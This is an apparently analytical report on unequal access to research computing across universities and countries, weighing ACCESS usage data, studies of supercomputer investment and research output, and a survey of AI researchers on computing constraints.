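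Heavy use by a few people can be fair, since some projects need far more computing than others. But it makes the number of GPUs per user a poor guide to how long a newcomer will wait. At some universities, groups that contribute money get priority, which Kitaeff and colleagues warn can favour disciplines with larger grants.

University clusters also affect who gets time on national supercomputers. Students and new researchers often need early results before they can write a competitive application, and they usually produce those results on a local machine. UNSW, Monash and Melbourne also pay NCI for guaranteed time, in addition to what their researchers win through the merit scheme. A researcher at a university with few GPUs and no such agreement has a harder time getting both early results and national computing time.

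### Private data centres

Some Australian academics are turning to private facilities, which may not suit their work, because the national machines are busy, according to Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026). The government is considering a rule that would make companies reserve part of their data centres' capacity for research and other public purposes.

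Such a rule could give researchers newer GPUs without the government having to buy them. It would probably help groups that train models or run many separate predictions. Simulation groups that need double precision might get less from it. Stickells argues that Australia needs public machines as well as reserved private capacity.

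## Who goes without, and what difference it makes

Free computing time on a national machine helps most when a researcher's own university has few GPUs. But in the United States, most users of the national machines work at the universities that do the most research, which tend to have the best clusters of their own.

### R1 universities on the national machines

From 2014 to 2023, R1 universities accounted for about 71 per cent of the users of NSF's national machines and roughly three quarters of the computing time, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*. The article doesn't name its source, but the figures appear to come from *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024), which covers the same ten years and gives 70.8 per cent of users and 77.3 per cent of computing time.

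R1 universities probably employ a large share of American researchers, because they do the most research, but neither source gives the figure. Their 71 per cent of users may therefore be close to what equal access would produce. The concentration looks much greater when measured by institution, because the article's analysis included 146 R1 universities, while ACCESS had served 2,082 research institutions by June 2026. But many of those institutions may have only a handful of people who need a supercomputer.

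Computing time per user is a better guide. The last column of the table shows each group's share of computing time divided by its share of users.

| Type of institution | Share of users | Share of computing time | Time per user (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 universities | 70.8% | 77.3% | 1.1 |
| Universities with high research activity (R2) | 8.3% | 5.8% | 0.7 |
| Larger universities that mainly award degrees up to master's level | 5.3% | 1.0% | 0.2 |
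| Government laboratories, companies and others without a classification | 5.7% | 8.2% | 1.4 |

A user at one of the larger master's universities used about a sixth as much computing as a user at an R1 university. Some of these users may have been students on a course who needed only a few hours. The figures measure only use, so they don't show how much more computing people wanted.

Most users at any kind of university use very little computing time. In the first 16 months of ACCESS, a tenth of the users accounted for about 90 per cent of the total, and a tenth of the project leaders for almost 80 per cent.

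The R1 figures probably also leave out many biologists. More than 35,000 people ran jobs through web portals in those 16 months, three times as many as submitted jobs directly, but they used only 3 per cent of the computing time. Half of them used I-TASSER, a program at the University of Michigan that predicts protein structures. Each portal runs everybody's jobs under one shared account, so the records don't show where these people work, and some may well be at small colleges.

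It is unclear whether access is spreading to new groups. White and colleagues found that the number of users grew steadily from 2014 to 2023, but the number of project leaders stayed flat. The extra users were mainly graduate students in existing groups. ACCESS now reports twice as many project leaders as XSEDE had, perhaps because its shorter applications attracted new groups. But White and colleagues counted only leaders whose groups had run jobs, so the two counts may not be comparable.

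### Germany, the poorer US states and Africa

In Germany, the type of institution makes an even clearer difference. In *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany*, Roth and Posner (2026) searched the websites of 102 institutions that teach computer science. They found clusters at 55 of the 64 universities but at only 8 of the 38 universities of applied sciences, which concentrate more on practical teaching. Ten of the university clusters had more than 50,000 processor cores, while four of the applied-science clusters had fewer than 1,000.

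An institution without a cluster of its own may still have access to one. In Baden-Württemberg, for example, several universities and universities of applied sciences can use a shared machine, bwUniCluster 3.0. The count also leaves out institutions without computer science degrees and any cluster that doesn't appear on a website.

Working at an institution with a cluster doesn't guarantee access either. Of the 87 clusters in the inventory, 10 serve only particular research groups, 49 require an application linked to a research project, and 12 require a proposal that other scientists review. Only 16 are open to the institution's members or available on a simple request. A student whose thesis isn't part of a funded project could have trouble getting time on most of them.

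The United States also has a gap between states. NSF runs a programme called EPSCoR for states that have traditionally won little of its research money, many of them rural. In the 2024 fiscal year, the median R1 university in these states spent $6.1 million on computing research, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*. This is spending on research about computing, so it is only indirect evidence of how many GPUs a biologist can use. The comparison also doesn't adjust for university size.

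Evidence from low-income countries is thin. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) quotes an estimate that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI researchers have the computing power they need for complex work, while the rest rely on limited free tools. It also reports that African researchers wait six days between versions of an experiment, compared with 30 minutes in the G7 countries. At those rates, a researcher in the G7 could try as many versions in about 30 hours as one in Africa could in a year. Both figures come from another publication, and Channing and Ghosh don't explain what kind of experiment they mean. The figures also describe AI researchers, who may need more computing than most biologists or climate scientists.

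Claims about richer countries can also rest on little evidence. Channing and Ghosh cite a survey by *Nature* of how satisfied scientists are with their computing, but its numbers match those from Khandelwal and colleagues' survey of 50 AI researchers, so the two are probably the same survey.

### Supercomputers, grants and papers

Several studies have tested whether universities with more computing power produce more research. The main difficulty is separating the effect of a supercomputer from the effect of extra scientists, because a rich university can pay for both.

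In *High Performance Computing Instrumentation and Research Productivity in U.S. Universities*, Apon, Ngo and colleagues (2010) made one of the first attempts to measure what difference investment in computing makes. They used the TOP500 list to identify universities that had invested heavily, and compared 193 universities with their own past records. When a university made one more appearance on the list, it received about $2.4 million more from NSF that year than it usually did (likely range $0.8 million to $4.1 million). It also published about 60 more papers (range 19 to 100).

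The paper sometimes describes these as gains per point of "ranking score", but that can't be right. The fastest computer on the list scores 500 points, so at $2.4 million a point it would bring in $1.2 billion.

The gains were also short-lived. Two years after an extra appearance, NSF funding was $3.1 million lower than usual and the university published 63 fewer papers. The three yearly estimates add up to a gain of only about 10 papers and a loss of about $2 million in NSF funding. Apon and colleagues offer several explanations, including that NSF records the whole of a multi-year grant in the year of the award, so a good year is likely to make the next few look poor. But their model explains less than 2 per cent of the ups and downs in a university's NSF funding, so other things matter far more.

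Comparing each university with its own past removes lasting differences in wealth, but not the effect of new money. A university that receives a large donation can buy a supercomputer and hire ten chemists in the same year. NSF also pays for some university supercomputers, and in those cases the grant comes before the computer. Apon and colleagues adjusted for the influence of grants and papers on each other, but not for the reasons a university bought its computer.

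Apon and Ngo's later study, *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities* (2014), measured how efficiently departments in individual subjects turn their resources into research. Chemistry departments at universities with a listed supercomputer were twice as efficient as those without, and civil engineering departments were 35 per cent more efficient, according to HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015). Physics departments gained less, and the results for biology were mixed. The study found no benefit in economics or English.

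This pattern suggests that the computers themselves made a difference, because chemists and engineers run many simulations and English scholars don't. But the study also found no benefit in computer science, and it did find one in history, where few people would have used a supercomputer. Something else about these universities, perhaps money, probably explains part of the result.

The TOP500 list is now much less useful for this kind of study. By November 2024, it included only 15 machines that US universities had paid for and owned, according to Snapp-Childs, Hancock and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing the value of advanced computing infrastructure for supporting research*. More recent studies therefore use universities' own records of their computing power and staff. Snapp-Childs and colleagues review this work and give results for Purdue University from 1999 to 2020. *Application of the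 cyberinfrastructure production function model to R1 institutions* applies the same method to five R1 universities from 2011 to 2023. The table shows how much more research the universities did in years with more computing power or more spending on computing staff. A teraflop is a trillion operations a second.

| Extra investment | Research spending | Papers | Doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 teraflops, Purdue | $1.3 million | 7 | 2 |
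| $100,000 of computing staff, Purdue | $14.3 million | 155 | 10 |
| 100 teraflops, five universities | $3.0 million | 20 | 1 |
| $100,000 of computing staff, five universities | $14.5 million | 137 | 8 |

These correlations probably arise because research, staff and computing power grew together, not because staff and computing power produced the extra research. If the effects were real, a university could hire ten more computing engineers and expect over $140 million of extra research a year. Purdue had more research, more staff and faster computers in 2020 than in 1999, so the three would be correlated even if none caused the others. Among the five universities, the larger ones would have more of all three. The calculations include only computing power and staff, and don't account for a university's wealth or size.

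The five-university paper also uses the relationship in reverse, to estimate how much computing a university needs for its existing research. The relationship may exist because research creates a need for computing, which is at least as plausible as the computing having produced the research.

Snapp-Childs and colleagues suggest that Purdue could link $100,000 of new computers to $6.45 million of extra research spending, but they miscalculated. They estimate that $100,000 buys about 200 teraflops, which by their table would correspond to about $2.6 million.

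Wang, Quang Huynh and Tang (2026) use a stronger method in *Powering Innovation*, comparing how universities changed after gaining a high-performance computing platform with how other universities changed over the same period. This controls for lasting differences between universities and for growth that affected all of them. They find that the platforms significantly improved "innovation efficiency", a measure of what universities produce from their research resources. The comparison would still mislead if universities tended to open a platform just as they received other new money.

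Part of the improvement came from attracting leading researchers. When a chemist moves to a university with a better computer, the university they left loses a researcher, so the benefit to science as a whole could be much smaller than the benefit to the new university.

A fairer test would follow similar research groups that applied for computing time and received different amounts. Australia's merit scheme would suit this well because it has to turn down much of what researchers request.

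### AI research at richer universities

AI research may show the effect of unequal access to computing more directly, because it began to need far more computing after deep learning took off in 2012. Ahmed and Wahed argued in 2020 that elite universities had since crowded less prestigious ones out of the leading AI conferences, partly because of this unequal access. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) summarises their argument.

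The timing fits, but counts of papers alone can't separate the effect of GPUs from the other effects of a university's wealth. Companies began hiring AI researchers in large numbers during the same years, and rich universities could better afford to compete on salaries and could pay for more PhD students.

The gap between universities and companies is now wider than the gap among universities. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. Companies dominate less in biology and weather forecasting, where academic groups have built models such as Boltz-1 and Astra that come close to Google's or match them.

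### A survey of 500 AI researchers

Gelles and colleagues doubted that computing was the main thing holding AI researchers back, so they surveyed researchers in 2022. They collected the email addresses of about 27,000 US authors from leading AI journals and conferences, and of nearly 4,000 people in industry. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Two thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia.

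Most respondents cared more about people than about GPUs. Asked about their most significant recent project, 90 per cent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of computing and 51 per cent for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52 per cent would first hire researchers or programmers, while about a fifth would first buy computing.

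Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of computing. Academics reported using about as many GPU-hours on their most demanding project as company researchers did, though the academics' GPUs may have been slower. The heaviest users, especially those in universities, worried most about computing.

The replies still show that computing limits many people. Over the previous two years, 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough computing power. More than half had rejected a project for that reason, although Gelles and colleagues emphasise the 43 per cent who never had. When asked what the government should provide, respondents chose grants most often, but more chose computing than data or technical staff.

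### People the survey missed

Researchers tend to choose projects that suit the computing power they have. One respondent who would have liked more wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Someone who plans this way can truthfully report never having rejected a project for lack of GPUs, because they never seriously consider projects that would need more.

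The academics on the mailing list had also all published in a leading journal or conference, so researchers who couldn't publish there for lack of GPUs would not have received the survey. One respondent complained that reviewers often reject papers for having too few experiments when the researchers lacked the computing power to run more. If everyone on the list received an invitation, fewer than 2 per cent replied, and they may differ from the rest in ways nobody can check.

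The survey is also old. It took place a few months before ChatGPT was released, when fewer AI projects depended on very large models. London Economics' evaluation of Britain's AI Research Resource has a similar gap, because it relied largely on people who had already received computing time.

Gelles and colleagues warn that giving everyone more computing could widen the gap between researchers, because people who already use a lot would be the quickest to use more. This is plausible, since a few people use ACCESS machines heavily. A programme meant to reach new users may therefore need to pay for training and technical help as well as GPUs.

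### Data, habits and other social barriers

Channing and Ghosh go further and argue that the main barriers to AI in science are social. Both work at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts shared models and datasets. They list four: poor cooperation between scientists and AI researchers, effort spent on narrow problems, scattered data, and unequal access to computing.

Their best evidence is about data. One team needed 329.5 hours over six months to bring just nine files from a cancer image archive into a common format, and found only 41 kinds of information that appeared in three or more of them. At $30 an hour, that work would cost nearly $10,000, enough to rent an H100 for about 3,350 hours at the late November price. But the GPU would have been of little use until somebody had standardized the files.

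In some fields, the data don't exist in any format. A typical cancer genetics study might measure 10,000 genes in only 100 patients, and a faster chip would not increase the number of patients. Channing and Ghosh also point out that universities give researchers little credit for preparing data, although a good dataset can remain useful for decades after newer models have replaced those first trained on it.

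AlphaFold has been cited as an example of what cooperation can achieve. Scientists had been collecting protein structures in a public database since 1971, and since 1994 they had run CASP, a blind contest for predicting new ones. Google DeepMind therefore had both the data and a clear way to measure success. Cooperation is a convincing but incomplete explanation, because every university had access to the same database and contest, and DeepMind also had far more computing power than most laboratories.

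Channing and Ghosh's argument is weaker on computing itself. They count unequal access as a social problem because people decide who gets the machines. By that definition, almost any shortage is social, even one that buying more GPUs would fix.

Some computing problems come from habit and organisation. Supercomputer centres usually design their storage for a few very large files, so a biologist who trains a machine-learning model on millions of small microscope images, each in its own file, can slow it down for everybody else. Packing the images into larger files solves this at almost no cost, but someone has to tell the biologist to do it.

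### Questions, partners and careers

A shortage of computing changes what scientists study. Of the projects described earlier, for example, the ArchesWeather team settled for a coarser grid, and the Wisconsin team behind METL moved on to smaller models.

These changes aren't always losses. A group with unlimited computing might never have looked for a design as cheap as Choi and Hong's Astra. Projects that nobody starts are probably the greater loss, but they are almost impossible to count.

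A shortage also affects who leads a project. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, researchers in EPSCoR states may find it easier to join a large computing project than to lead one, because leading often requires equipment and administrative staff that their universities are still building up. A partner gets access to the computers and shares the credit, but usually has less say over the research question.

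Some researchers leave universities. In Gelles and colleagues' survey, heavy users of computing were more likely to consider it an important factor in leaving academia. The survey doesn't show how many people left for that reason, and companies also offer much higher salaries.

Training programmes can be as concentrated in a few institutions as programmes that buy hardware. Schmidt Sciences supports about 160 postdoctoral fellows a year who learn to use AI in their own science. They get mentors in both fields and access to computing. Channing and Ghosh recommend this model, but the fellowships are at only nine universities worldwide. A biologist elsewhere has to find GPUs and expert help separately.

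### Fewer, larger grants

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that NSF's total funding held steady in the 2025 fiscal year, but the number of new grants fell by about 20 per cent and the success rate for applications fell from 26 to 19 per cent. If NSF spent as much on new grants as it had the year before, the average new grant was about 25 per cent larger.

A researcher needs about four applications on average to win one grant at a success rate of 26 per cent, and more than five at 19 per cent. If each application takes three weeks, winning a grant now requires about 16 weeks of writing instead of 12. Overhead doesn't pay for the time spent on failed applications, and a professor with a heavy teaching load may not have the extra four weeks.

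Large grants have advantages for computing. One grant of $2 million can pay for a shared cluster and an engineer to run it, while ten grants of $200,000 might pay for ten workstations that sit idle half the time. But the nine groups without a grant then depend on the tenth for time on the cluster, and they also face tighter limits on ACCESS.

Research spending in computer science is becoming more concentrated in the best-funded departments. In a survey of 57 US departments that award PhDs, annual research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed. The survey doesn't cover biology or physics departments, or colleges that mainly teach undergraduates.

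Short deadlines also favour universities that already have a grants office and partners. In March 2026, the US Department of Energy offered $293 million for AI in science, with a first deadline about six weeks later. A professor who had to find partners, plan the computing and write the budget alone would have struggled to apply in time.

Success then makes the next application easier, because a university can use its grant income to pay for better computers and more support staff. Promotion often depends on winning grants too, which gives young researchers a reason to study whatever is easiest to fund. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* bases this account partly on its authors' experience and calls for surveys to find out how common these effects are.

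*Stony the Road We Trod* (Lynch, 2025) describes the pressure on historically Black colleges and universities to join the leading research universities by seeking R1 status, which promises prestige, more overhead income and greater purchasing power. Some observers worry that these institutions could neglect their traditional role of widening access to education.

NSF used to run the CISE Research Initiation Initiative for new computer scientists outside the leading research universities. Its latest call for applications is archived and inactive.
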